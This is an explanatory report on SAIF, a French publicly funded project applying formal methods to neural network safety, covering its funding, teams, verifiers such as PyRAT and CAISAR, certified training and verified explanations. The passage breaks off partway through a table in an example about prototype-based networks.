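# SAIF (Safe AI through Formal Methods), a project of France's national AI research programme

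## What SAIF is, who runs it and what it set out to do

SAIF (Safe AI through Formal Methods) is a publicly funded French research project on the safety of machine-learned systems, especially neural networks. It uses formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying what a system must do and proving that it does so. Its seven research teams held their kick-off meeting in November 2023. Caterina Urban of Inria, France's national institute for digital science, coordinates the project with Zakaria Chihani of CEA-List, the digital-technology institute of the French atomic energy commission (CEA).

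*Safe AI through Formal Methods*, SAIF's statement of purpose, says that formal methods have long been used in software whose failure can kill people, and that a growing number of standards require them there. Programmers write such software as instructions, which a colleague or a tool can check against a written requirement. In machine learning, a training procedure instead adjusts many numbers until a network gives acceptable answers on a set of examples. SAIF's premise is that formal methods can still be made to work on these networks, but only after a good deal of rethinking.

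### A place in the national AI programme

SAIF is one of the first nine projects of PEPR IA, France's national research programme on artificial intelligence. Three public research bodies lead the programme: CEA, Inria and the CNRS, the national centre for scientific research. The programme has a budget of €73 million over six years, according to the launch press release, CEA's *Lancement du PEPR Intelligence artificielle* (2024). ANR, the national research agency, administers the money, which comes from France 2030, a €54 billion public investment plan. PEPR IA launched publicly on 25 March 2024, four months after SAIF's teams first met.

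The nine topics came out of a national consultation. According to *PEPR IA*, a page by LISN, a computer science laboratory at Paris-Saclay, the programme's three leaders and a committee of five experts worked through 252 responses and kept the topics that had enough researchers behind them. The nine projects planned to hire more than 150 doctoral students, over half of them with supervisors from two teams in the same project. In slides from summer 2024, CNRS (2024) put the nine projects' share of the budget at about €43 million, with about €12 million for chairs to attract researchers to France and about €12 million for later calls.

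That averages a little under €5 million per project, but any one project's budget may be far from the average. SAIF's homepage gives neither a budget nor an end date. The kick-off slides (SAIF, 2023) list the project's duration only as an item for discussion, with no figure. The dates 2023 to 2029 in CNRS's *National research programme Artificial intelligence (PEPR IA)* are for the whole programme.

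SAIF is one of the programme's projects on trustworthy AI. Others include FOUNDRY, which works on a theory of robustness against attacks, corrupted data and changing environments, and REDEEM, which works on decentralised learning. The CNRS slides summarise SAIF's part of the work as formal verification and design for validation.

### The seven teams

Urban belongs to ANTIQUE, a team at Inria Paris. She specialises in abstract interpretation, which means computing with simple sets guaranteed to contain every possible behaviour of a program or network. Chihani's laboratory at CEA-List, LSL, contributes most of the software, including PyRAT, a verifier for neural networks, and CAISAR, a platform that gives access to several verifiers. Chihani credits the grant ANR-23-PEIA-0006 in the slides *Characterizing AI Trustworthiness through Formal and Empirical Methods*. The slides also describe two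 doctoral projects, one that CEA and Inria already shared, with Urban as co-director, and another in preparation with LMF.

The programmes of two project meetings best show what the other teams contribute. At LIX, the computer science laboratory of Institut Polytechnique de Paris, Eric Goubault and Sylvie Putot work on quantitative verification, which estimates how probable a violation is and not only whether one can occur. Their colleague Sergio Mover studies abstractions for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. LaBRI in Bordeaux contributes program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from a specification. Nathanaël Fijalkow has headed its Synthesis team since 2024, according to AIhub's *Nathanaël Fijalkow*, and his research also covers games and automata.

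LMF, the formal methods laboratory of Université Paris-Saclay, covers the widest range of topics. In April 2026 Benedikt Bollig spoke about provable coordination between agents built on large language models, and Kerian Thuillier about fitting models of chemical reactions to measured data (SAIF, 2026). There is little evidence about the remaining two teams, SuMo and TAU. Eric Fabre of SuMo, a team at Inria Rennes, gave a talk on "soft automata" in January 2025. Guillaume Charpiat of TAU, a machine-learning team at Inria Saclay, attended the same meeting, but SAIF's *Scientific meeting 2025* (2025) lists no talk by him, and nobody from TAU appears among the 2026 participants. TAU may well contribute in ways that a meeting programme does not record, but it is the only team on the original list that works mainly on machine learning itself.

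### Networks, properties and proofs

A trained neural network is, mathematically, a function N that takes a list of numbers (the pixels of a picture, say, or the readings of several sensors) and returns another list. A safety property then consists of a set X of inputs and a set Y of allowed outputs, and the network satisfies the property if

N(X) ⊆ Y, where N(X) = {N(x) : x ∈ X}.

This inclusion means that every input in X leads to an output in Y. For a network that estimates an aircraft's braking distance, X could be all combinations of speed, weight and runway condition within the aircraft's operating limits, and Y all distances between two bounds. Verification means either proving the inclusion or finding an input in X whose output falls outside Y. A proof covers every input in X, while testing checks only some of them, because there are usually far too many to try one by one.

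The property that researchers have studied most is local robustness. Take a network that sorts inputs into classes and gives each class i a score Nᵢ(x), so that its decision is the class with the highest score. The network is locally robust at an input x₀, for changes up to a size ε, if

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε: argmaxᵢ Nᵢ(x) = argmaxᵢ Nᵢ(x₀).

The expression ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change in any single number of the input. If x₀ is a photograph, the formula means that the decision stays the same if no pixel changes by more than ε. This is a special case of N(X) ⊆ Y, where X is the set of all photographs within ε of the original and Y is the set of score lists in which the original class still comes first.

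Other useful properties fit the pattern less neatly. In earlier work, which included a collaboration with Airbus on a braking-distance network, Urban proved that a network's predictions do not depend on certain sensitive inputs. Such a proof has to compare the outputs for pairs of inputs across the whole input space, so a single set Y of allowed outputs cannot express the property.

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved really holds, and complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a yes or no answer. A verifier that tracks only the range of each neuron, for example, is sound but incomplete. Consider a very small network whose input x lies between −1 and 1. Two inner neurons compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and the output is their sum. The output equals |x|, so it never exceeds 1. But each neuron ranges from 0 to 1, so the verifier calculates that the output lies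 between 0 and 2. This is enough to prove that the output stays below 2.5, but not that it stays below 1.5, which is also true, because the two separate ranges do not record that one neuron is always zero when the other is positive.

This trade-off is usual in abstract interpretation. Whatever holds for the larger, simpler set also holds for everything inside it, but the analysis sometimes answers "unknown". In her habilitation thesis, *Static Analyses for the Properties, Programs, and People of Tomorrow*, Urban explains that such an answer may reflect a real error or a false alarm produced by the approximation. The trade-off is unavoidable for computer programs in general, since no algorithm can decide the correctness of every program. Common kinds of neural network are simpler, and complete verifiers exist for them. These typically work by splitting the problem into cases. In the small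 example, treating negative and positive x separately gives the exact answer but takes two analyses instead of one. In the worst case, the number of analyses doubles with every further neuron of this kind.

### Why machine learning resists formal methods

A proof needs a specification, a precise statement of the required behaviour, but most tasks that people give to neural networks don't have one. The kick-off slides illustrate the problem with the question "what is a human in an image?" Nobody can write down the set of all pixel patterns that show a person. Developers usually train a network because they can't write such a definition, and they have a large collection of examples instead.

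Local robustness is popular largely because it avoids this problem. It requires only that the network's decision stay the same for pictures close to a given one, so nobody has to define a human. But the guarantee covers only pictures close to those that someone chose to check, and a network can be robust even if it mistakes a pedestrian for a lamppost. Urban reports that she encountered this inadequacy in practice while collaborating with the company Fujitsu. She and her colleagues turned from the robustness of a prediction to the robustness of its explanation, and explainability has since become a major line of research in SAIF.

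Networks are also monolithic. Engineers verify ordinary software in parts, giving each function its own small specification and combining the proofs into a proof of the whole. A trained network rarely has parts with separate jobs, so the verifier must deal with all of it at once. The slides mention hundreds of millions of parameters, and the largest language models have many times more. Size hinders complete methods most, since the number of cases can double with each neuron. For incomplete methods, its main effect is a loss of precision from layer to layer.

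The variety of networks is another difficulty. They differ in their architecture and in their activation functions, the simple non-linear operations inside each neuron, and a good approximation for one operation does not carry over to another. Beyond the standard case, the statement of purpose lists graph neural networks, which process data about linked objects, and recurrent networks, which process sequences, as targets. It also mentions two kinds of data other than images, time series and spectrometry. The last two difficulties on the project's list are that learned systems are stochastic and uncertain, and that they are opaque, so their parameters may contain a harmful bias that nobody can identify by reading them.

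### Three objectives, five work packages

The project's three objectives follow the stages of ordinary software development: specifying a learned system, validating it, and guiding its design so that it becomes more trustworthy and easier to verify. Under the third objective, if a finished network is too large or too irregular for a proof, researchers can try to build one that is smaller or more regular.

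SAIF organised its objectives into five work packages. Two cover validation, one for different kinds of system and one for different kinds of property, and the fifth covers explainability. Chihani's slides list the tasks in which CEA has a role, so they show only part of each package.

| Work package | Tasks with a CEA role |
|---|---|
| 1. Specifying ML-based systems | Principled synthetic data generation |
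| 2. Verifying heterogeneous systems | Open, modular, unifying verification framework; advanced neural network architectures |
| 3. Verifying heterogeneous properties | Generator-based properties |
| 4. Designing ML-based systems | Monitoring, harnesses and fail-safe procedures; principled training approaches |
| 5. Explainability-aware formal methods | Verification for explainability and explainability for verification; case-based reasoning |

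Some of this work uses testing rather than proof. For the task on synthetic data, CEA contributes AIMOS, a metamorphic testing tool. The user specifies how a change to the input should affect the output (for example, a darker photograph of a car should still be classified as a car), and the tool generates test cases to check whether the network behaves that way. These tests can expose failures but cannot rule them out. The task on architectures extends the verifier PyRAT to recurrent and graph networks, to transformers (the architecture behind large language models) and to quantized networks, which store their numbers at low precision to save memory. Under training, Chihani lists certified training, which makes a network's robustness easier to prove afterwards, and sparsification, which removes connections.

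CEA had much of this software before the project began. On the slide about the unifying framework, which builds on CAISAR, Chihani jokingly tells the other partners not to worry, since CEA is not starting from nothing. This matters when judging SAIF by its tools, because the project extends several existing tools and created few new ones.

The kick-off slides list the expected outcomes as methods that scale better, new abstractions, open-source tools and benchmarks, frameworks for specifying trustworthiness, and guidelines for designing systems that people can verify. The slides include no numerical targets, such as a network size or a number of industrial uses.

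### Publications and meetings

In April 2026, SAIF's own list, *Publications* (2025), contained 32 documents: 21 conference papers, five journal articles, three preprints, one item filed as proceedings, one report and one doctoral thesis. Judging by their titles, about a dozen concern the verification, robust training or explanation of learned models, and about eight concern the theory of abstract interpretation or the analysis of ordinary programs. Five deal with reinforcement learning, planning or program synthesis, and the remaining seven have no common theme.

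A few entries are far from AI safety. One is about permanent faults in asynchronous circuits, two are about the language of personal narratives, and another is a survey of distributed computing inspired by biology. The grant also does not account for everything on the list. Three papers appeared at conferences within about two months of the kick-off, one in December 2023 and two in January 2024, so most of the work on them must have been done before the project began.

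The subject matter shifted somewhat between the two meetings. Each had nine talks and set aside time for reporting to ANR. In January 2025 Sasha Cuau of CEA-List spoke in general terms about the formal verification of transformers. By April 2026 the topic had narrowed to a new abstraction of the softmax, the operation by which a transformer turns scores into weights that sum to one. Bollig's talk on coordinating language-model agents was at the same meeting. Neither transformers nor language-model agents appear in the project's statement of purpose. PEPR IA (2026) announced that all nine initial projects would be reviewed in June 2026 at the programme's annual conference in Rennes.

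## How SAIF's partners specify and verify neural networks

An engineer who has compressed a neural network to fit on a small chip may want to prove that its answers always stay close to those of the original. To do so, the engineer has to state that property precisely and then give it to a verifier. CEA-List has built CAISAR for stating properties and PyRAT for proving them.

### Stating the property in CAISAR

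CAISAR is an open-source platform that came out of Confiance.ai, a French programme on trusted AI. CEA-List's *AI robustness and safety characterization software* mentions CAISAR's use in weld inspection at the carmaker Renault. In *The CAISAR Platform*, Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) describe a later version and say that SAIF's grant funded part of the work.

One of their examples is close to the engineer's question. Two networks each take five numbers between 0 and 1. Writing N₁(x) and N₂(x) for their first outputs, the property is

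for every x in [0,1]⁵: −0.125 ≤ N₁(x) − N₂(x) ≤ 0.125.

In CAISAR, this takes nine lines of WhyML, a language from Why3, an established platform for proving ordinary programs correct. VNN-LIB 1.0, the usual format for verifiers at the time, could not express it because each file describes the inputs and outputs of a single network.

CAISAR gets round this by moving part of the property into the network. It builds a larger network that contains copies of both originals, feeds them the same input and subtracts one output from the other. The property then reduces to keeping the larger network's output between −0.125 and 0.125, which has the usual form N(X) ⊆ Y. CAISAR can send that to any of several existing provers without modifying them. It supports nine tools in all, including PyRAT and α,β-CROWN. The latter, developed by a group of mostly American universities, has been the strongest verifier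 of recent years.

In this case every prover that Alberti and colleagues tried ran out of time. They also tested a property of two chained networks, where the second takes the first one's output as its input. One prover rejected the property, probably because it had found a counterexample, while PyRAT and another tool reached the one-hour limit without an answer. CAISAR has therefore done more to expand the range of properties people can state than the range they can prove.

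The same technique helps with a more everyday problem, the "embedding gap" between the property an expert writes and the one a prover checks. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. One of its properties is that if another aircraft is far away and much slower, the network's score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1500. An expert would write distances and speeds in ordinary units, but the networks take rescaled numbers, so people usually rescale the property by hand before giving it to a verifier. In CAISAR, the rescaling is part of the written specification, and the platform builds it into the network. This makes the proof slower. Of ten ACAS Xu properties, PyRAT proved six in the rescaled form but only two in the original units, and it timed out on the rest.

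Running several provers on the same property can also expose faults in the provers. The Python version of Marabou, another verifier, reported counterexamples to three ACAS Xu properties that in fact hold. Alberti and colleagues traced this to an inconsistency between two versions of Marabou and informed its developers.

Some properties still cannot be handled, such as those of the form "for every input there is another input such that...". The common format has partly caught up with CAISAR. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes VNN-LIB 2.0, a version of the format released that year, which allows several networks in one property. PyRAT's developers have already added support for it.

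### How PyRAT reaches a verdict

CEA has developed PyRAT since 2019. It is closed source, with a free licence for academic research. SAIF lists a conference paper on PyRAT among its publications, but *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025) acknowledges funding from other French and European grants.

The smallest possible comparison of two networks is enough to show how it works. Each network has one neuron:

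a = ReLU(x + 1), b = ReLU(x + 0.5), for x in [0,1].

ReLU(z), one of the most widely used activation functions, means max(0, z). The property is that a is always greater than b, so y = a − b is always positive.

PyRAT first looks for a counterexample, using random inputs and adversarial attacks, which steer the search towards a violation. If it finds one, the property is false and the analysis ends. In this example, no counterexample exists, so PyRAT attempts a proof. It encloses the input set in a simple kind of set, called an abstract domain, and computes how each layer transforms that set. The table shows the calculation for two domains, intervals and zonotopes.

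| Quantity | As an interval | As a zonotope |
|---|---|---|
| x | [0, 1] | 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ |
| a = ReLU(x + 1) | [1, 2] | 1.5 + 0.5ε₁ |
| b = ReLU(x + 0.5) | [0.5, 1.5] | 1 + 0.5ε₁ |
| y = a − b | [−0.5, 1.5] | 0.5 |

The last step is to check whether the result lies within Y, here the positive numbers. The interval [−0.5, 1.5] contains negative numbers, so the verdict is "unknown". However, y could be −0.5 only if x were 0 in the first network and 1 in the second. This is impossible because x is the same in both, but the intervals don't record that.

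A zonotope keeps that record by writing every quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns ε₁, ε₂ and so on, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. Both neurons depend on ε₁ in the same way, so the subtraction cancels it and leaves exactly 0.5, which proves the property.

The example is easy because both neurons always receive positive inputs, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Now take ReLU(z) for z between −1 and 1. Its graph bends at zero, and no linear expression can follow the bend. PyRAT therefore encloses the graph between two parallel lines, with a new unknown for the gap between them:

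ReLU(z) → 0.5z + 0.25 + 0.25ε₂.

This gives the range [−0.5, 1], while the true range is [0, 1]. PyRAT always runs intervals alongside its other domains, and here the interval is exact, so it can correct the range of this one neuron. But the error may return in later layers. If the next layer computes ReLU(z) − z, the true range is again [0, 1], but intervals give [−1, 2] and the zonotope gives [−0.5, 1].

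When the verdict is "unknown", PyRAT can split the problem and analyse the parts separately. Splitting at z = 0 removes the error, because the ReLU is 0 for negative z and z for positive z, and a zonotope represents both exactly. Such splits make PyRAT complete on ReLU networks, though in practice it often stops at a time limit.

### What splitting costs

PyRAT can split either the range of an input or the state of a neuron, and the better choice depends mainly on the number of inputs. Lemesle and colleagues tested both on a network with seven inputs and 75 inner neurons that detects broken mooring lines on offshore platforms. Without splitting, a single analysis settled none of the network's four properties. Splitting the inputs proved all four in 95 seconds, but one property needed 10,113 analyses. Splitting neurons, with a more precise kind of zonotope, reduced that number to 1,067, but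 each analysis took longer, so the total time was almost the same.

On ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, splitting the inputs worked very well. With the more precise zonotopes, PyRAT proved 138 of 186 properties, found counterexamples to 47 and left one undecided. Images are much harder. For a network of 2.5 million parameters that sorts small photographs into 100 classes, the researchers gave PyRAT 100 seconds per picture to prove local robustness around 100 pictures. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and splitting these inputs therefore proved nothing more than a single analysis did. Splitting neurons raised the number of proofs from 8 to 32. PyRAT also found 12 counterexamples and left 56 cases undecided.

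An ACAS Xu property applies to a range of flight situations that an engineer can describe in words. Working with PyRAT's developers, Airbus used this to design a hybrid system that relies on the network only in situations where PyRAT has verified it. By contrast, each of the 32 image proofs covers only one photograph and tiny changes to it.

The theory also assumes exact numbers, but computers round them, and many small errors could in principle make a false statement appear proven. To prevent this, PyRAT rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. It can do this only on an ordinary processor (CPU), because it can't control the rounding on a graphics processor (GPU). Users who need a GPU to handle a large network therefore lose this protection. The experiment on photographs also lacked it, because it ran on a GPU.

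### PyRAT in competition

VNN-COMP, a competition for verifiers, has run every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on rented cloud machines of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an answer of "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each set of problems gets 100.

PyRAT came third in its first competition, in 2023. It came second of eight tools in 2024 (Brix, Bak and colleagues, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*) and third of seven in 2025, behind α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026 it came third of 13. CEA has some involvement in the event, as Julien Girard-Satabin of CEA-List, one of CAISAR's developers, co-authored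 the 2026 report.

| Main track, 2026 | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |

PyRAT solved 2,679 of the 3,373 problems, about 79%, against 94% for the winner, α,β-CROWN. It found nearly as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only four fifths as many proofs, which fits its difficulties with image networks. Ladner and colleagues recorded no wrong answers from PyRAT, while eight of the other tools gave at least one. This is good evidence that PyRAT's proofs are reliable, although a false proof goes unnoticed unless someone finds a counterexample.

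The runner-up, Vibecheck, is a few months old. Researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It combines mostly known techniques, including zonotopes. Building a competitive verifier evidently no longer takes years of programming, so a group like CEA's may gain more from developing new methods than from better implementing old ones.

The largest network in 2026 was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, and some of the VGGNet16 problems change only a single pixel. In the benchmark for vision transformers, which apply the architecture of language models to images, the networks had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers. The problems allowed each pixel to change by at most 1/255 of its range.

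Transformers are difficult to verify partly because they use softmax. A verifier can split a problem into cases where ReLU is exactly linear, but this doesn't work for softmax, which involves exponentials and a division. PyRAT now supports softmax, but SAIF's publication list has no paper on the new abstraction from the April 2026 meeting.

### Exact treatment of a few neurons

Extra computing time often helps little. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025), a paper on SAIF's publication list, reports tests of α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers whose developers had made no effort to ease verification. Raising the time limit from 30 to 2,000 seconds per image increased the share of images proved robust by at most five percentage points. Between 20% and 58% of the images, depending on the network, stayed undecided. One of the hardest networks to verify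 had only 500 ReLUs, while α,β-CROWN decided every image for a network with over 100,000 ReLUs that had been trained to be easy to verify.

Their alternative builds on mixed-integer programming, a standard method for optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU whose input can have either sign gets a variable that is 0 when the neuron is off and 1 when it is on. This describes the network exactly, but with K such variables a solver may have to consider up to 2ᴷ combinations. If the variables may also take values between 0 and 1, the problem becomes easy to solve, but the description is only approximate. Partial mixed-integer programming restricts the variables to 0 or 1 for just a few dozen neurons and approximates the others. It computes bounds for every neuron, layer by layer, using the tighter bounds from each layer to compute those for the next.

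To choose which neurons to treat exactly, Liao and colleagues solve the approximate version of the problem once. Where a neuron's value in that solution differs from the ReLU's true output, the approximation has introduced an error, and they estimate how much that error affects the bound they want. If the estimate is zero, treating that neuron exactly cannot help. For the same accuracy, this rule needs about a sixth as many exact neurons as an earlier one.

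The complete procedure runs α,β-CROWN for 10 or 30 seconds and then applies the new method to the images still undecided. It reduced the undecided share to between 8% and 15%, with an average time of 46 to 420 seconds per image, on networks of up to about two million parameters. This is a large gain, since more time alone had achieved almost nothing on these problems. The procedure relies on Gurobi, a commercial solver. Lemesle and colleagues warn that solvers of this general kind often don't guard against rounding errors, so they wrote their own optimisation method for PyRAT.

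### Bounding the probability of a violation

A yes or no answer about whether a network satisfies a property is too crude for some purposes, because it doesn't distinguish a network that fails on one input in a billion from one that fails on half of them. Engineers may also know that some inputs are much more likely than others, but they seldom know exactly how likely. In *A Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer Approach to the Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks*, Goubault and Putot (2024) address both problems by computing guaranteed bounds on the probability of a violation when the input distribution is only partly known.

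Goubault and Putot give the example of an input that follows a normal distribution whose mean and variance are known only to within certain ranges. Suppose a sensor's error has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean somewhere between −0.5 and 0.5. The probability that the error exceeds 2 can then only be narrowed to between 0.6% and 6.7%. A probability box, or p-box, records such a range for every threshold.

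The method divides the probability among many small sets of inputs, without assuming how it is spread within each set. It follows these sets through the network's layers as zonotopes, much as PyRAT does. The combined probability of the sets that end up entirely in the forbidden region is a lower bound on the probability of a violation, and the combined probability of all sets that at least touch the region is an upper bound. On ACAS Xu and other standard examples, Goubault and Putot balanced precision and speed better than earlier probabilistic methods, which also needed more exact knowledge of the inputs.

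The guarantee is only as reliable as the p-box, which somebody has to justify from data or engineering knowledge. The bounds can also be much wider than necessary, because every approximation of a ReLU enlarges the sets and makes more of them touch the forbidden region. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation*, Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot (2026) acknowledge that the earlier method is too conservative and use sampling instead.

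## How formal methods shape training, explanation and program synthesis

The tests by Liao and colleagues showed that how easily a verifier can handle a network depends heavily on how its developers trained it. SAIF's partners therefore also use formal methods while a model is being built, and afterwards to explain its decisions.

### Certified training

Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. For local robustness, the relevant loss is the worst one that any allowed change can cause:

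L*(x, y) = max L(N(x′), y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε,

where y is the correct class of the input x. Computing this maximum exactly is as hard as verifying the network, so it is out of the question during training. But two approximations bracket it. An adversarial attack finds one bad input, and the loss there, L_adv, can only be too low. Interval bounds, the cheapest of the enclosures that verifiers use, give a loss L_ver that can only be too high.

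Training on L_adv alone produces networks that resist attacks well but that verifiers can rarely prove robust. Training on L_ver alone makes proofs easy and costs accuracy. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, mixed the two with a coefficient α between 0 and 1:

L_α = (1 − α) L_adv + α L_ver.

When α is near 0, the network stays hard to verify, even for complete verifiers. When α is near 1, interval bounds are often enough for a proof, but the network makes more mistakes on ordinary images because training also penalises it for errors that exist only in the approximation. De Palma did most of this work at Imperial College London, and the paper lists SAIF as one of several funders.

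The results are clearest for very small changes. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the best earlier network from interval-only training classified 68% of test images correctly and was provably robust to changes of up to 2/255 of a pixel's range on 56%. The mixed loss raised these figures to 80% and 63%. For changes of up to 8/255, it improved accuracy from 49% to 53% but left the provable share at 35%, and a specialised architecture called SortNet did better on both measures. All these figures may be slightly optimistic, because De Palma and colleagues tuned their methods on the test images, as is usual in this area.

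The best α was about 0.5 for the larger changes and below 0.01 for the smaller ones, where complete verifiers are more effective and the network doesn't have to be as easy to verify. De Palma and colleagues found that the best α often isn't the one that brings L_α closest to the true worst case, so developers have to find it by trial and error.

### Certified training against actual attacks

Most developers measure a network's robustness by attacking it, because verifiers don't work on the networks they use. Certified training has a poor reputation by this measure. De Palma, Durand and colleagues from Inria and CEA, partly funded by SAIF, investigated whether it deserves that reputation. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024), they tuned certified training to resist attacks and compared it with ordinary adversarial training.

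They were mainly interested in a failure called catastrophic overfitting. The usual attack in adversarial training takes several steps towards an input that the network handles worse, and each step adds computation. A one-step attack needs much less computation, but a network can learn to resist that single step while its accuracy under multi-step attacks collapses to almost zero. Multi-step training tends to produce networks with tighter interval bounds, so the researchers suspected that tightening the bounds directly might prevent the collapse.

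Depth was an obstacle. Intervals widen from layer to layer, and in an 18-layer network that is popular in this field, L_ver at the start of training was more than 10¹⁰ times as large as in the 5- and 7-layer networks they also tested. In a weighted sum, such a term drowns out everything else. They therefore relied mostly on a second loss from the 2023 paper, which mixes the logarithms:

L_α = L_adv^(1−α) · L_ver^α.

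If L_adv is 2, L_ver is 10¹⁰ and α is 0.1, the weighted sum is about a billion, while this product is about 19. The team also devised ForwAbs, a substitute that needs less computation. It adds to L_adv a penalty on a rough estimate of the width of the output intervals. The estimate takes one pass through the network, with every weight replaced by its absolute value, while proper interval bounds take about two passes.

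All these methods could prevent the collapse on CIFAR-10. The table shows the percentage of test images that the 7-layer network, after a long training run, still classified correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. CIFAR-100 contains similar photographs in 100 classes.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 16/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 24/255 | CIFAR-100, ε = 24/255 |
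|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step attack with noise | 37.8 | 7.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Five-step attack | 37.3 | 18.2 | 11.5 | 5.5 |
| Ten-step attack | 40.1 | 21.1 | 15.1 | 6.2 |
| One-step attack, logarithmic mix | 38.4 | 20.7 | 14.8 | 3.3 |
| One-step attack, ForwAbs | 37.9 | 17.6 | 14.4 | 4.3 |
| Interval bounds only | 29.4 | 21.7 | 16.7 | 3.8 |

On CIFAR-10, the logarithmic mix beat five-step training at every size of change, and interval bounds alone beat ten-step training at the two larger sizes. At 24/255, interval bounds also proved 16.6% of the images robust, nearly all of the 16.7% that survived the attacks. Both figures are low, since a network that gave the same answer for every image would score 10% on the dataset's ten equally common classes. Tuning for such large changes also considerably reduced accuracy on unmodified images.

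Certified training did not help on CIFAR-100, where multi-step attacks gave the best results on every network. The researchers attribute this to the larger number of classes. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the one-step method never collapsed on the 18-layer network, so there was little to gain. ForwAbs helped slightly, but the weighted-sum loss caused a collapse at 12/255. On the same network, methods tuned for the largest changes did much worse than plain one-step training on CIFAR-10 at 12/255. Certified training can therefore replace computationally heavy attacks on an easy dataset with large changes, but there is little evidence yet that it can do so on harder tasks.

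### Explanations that guarantee the decision

A robustness proof covers small changes to the whole input, but it doesn't identify which parts of the input determine the decision. Common explanation methods highlight influential pixels without guaranteeing that those pixels are enough to determine it.

An abductive explanation does. Let κ(x) be the network's decision on an input x, and let v be a particular input with κ(v) = c. A set E of input features is an abductive explanation if

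for every x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in E, then κ(x) = c.

It is minimal if no proper subset of E has the same property.

The logical function f = x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃) has the value 1 at the input (1, 1, 1). Fixing x₁ and x₂ at 1 guarantees this value, whatever x₃ is. Fixing x₁ alone is not enough, because x₂ and x₃ could both be 0, and fixing x₂ alone is not enough, because x₁ could be 0. So {x₁, x₂} is a minimal explanation and, by symmetry, so is {x₁, x₃}. The set {x₂, x₃} is not an explanation, because x₁ could be 0.

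The usual way to find a minimal explanation is to start with all the features fixed and try to release them one at a time. Releasing x₁ could change the value, so it stays fixed. Releasing x₂ cannot change the value while x₁ and x₃ are fixed, so it is released. Then x₃ has to stay fixed, which gives the explanation {x₁, x₃}. Trying x₃ before x₂ would have given {x₁, x₂}, so the result depends on the order.

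For image classifiers, researchers usually let the released pixels vary only by up to ε. For each attempt to release a pixel, the verifier then has to solve a local robustness problem in which only some of the pixels may change. A handwritten digit from MNIST has 784 pixels, so it needs up to 784 verifier calls. With a limit of 60 seconds per call, that could take 13 hours.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) computed explanations for one of the networks from the 2023 work on mixed losses, which has about 230,000 ReLUs. Even with the paper's faster algorithm, an explanation took about four hours per digit and contained 452 pixels on average. The verifier ran out of time on every one of these pixels without finding a case where letting it vary changed the decision, so the experiment did not show that any of them mattered.

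The remedy was partly a new definition. When the verifier runs out of time on a pixel, the older procedure keeps that pixel fixed in all later calls, while the new one lets it vary. This makes changed decisions much easier to find. The explanation then has two levels: pixels for which the verifier found a changed decision, and pixels it couldn't settle. On the same digits, the new procedure found 207 pixels of the first kind and 249 of the second in about 74 minutes. However, a changed decision may also depend on changes to the unsettled pixels, so it doesn't prove that a pixel matters by itself.

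The FaVeX algorithm reduces the computation the calls require. It tries to release pixels in large groups, halves any group that fails, and switches to single pixels once a group of one has failed. It can also reuse the case splits from the previous call, which usually differs by only one pixel. When it searches for an input that changes the decision, it starts from the one that came closest in the last search and varies only the newly released pixel.

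FaVeX saves a lot of time on small networks. For traffic signs and a network with 100 ReLUs, it was about 16 times as fast as the best earlier method, cutting the average time from 477 seconds to 30. On the network with 230,000 ReLUs, it was about 1.8 times as fast as the better of two earlier methods for digits but only 5% faster for CIFAR-10 photographs, and reusing case splits did not help. The figures for this larger network are averages over only three images each. Outside SAIF, *FAME*, by Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, uses abstract interpretation to discard irrelevant features without having to choose an order.

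The explanations for the large network are also too long for a person to learn much from them. They cover more than half of each digit and about 70% of each photograph.

### Explaining by learned parts

CEA's researchers have tried units larger than pixels in their work on case-based reasoning networks, which classify an image by comparing parts of it with prototypes, typical parts of training images that the network selects during training. *CaBRNet, an open-source library for developing and evaluating Case-Based Reasoning Models* (Xu-Darme, Varasse and colleagues, 2024) presents a single framework for designs of this kind, because differences between the original programs made the designs hard to compare.

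Such a network first turns the image into a grid of patches, each described by a list of numbers. It measures how similar each patch is to each prototype and keeps the highest similarity for each prototype. A weighted sum of these similarities gives the score for each class. The original design, ProtoPNet, shows the few prototypes with the highest similarities as the explanation for its decision.

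Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, showed with an invented example how this can mislead. A network distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins with five prototypes:

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
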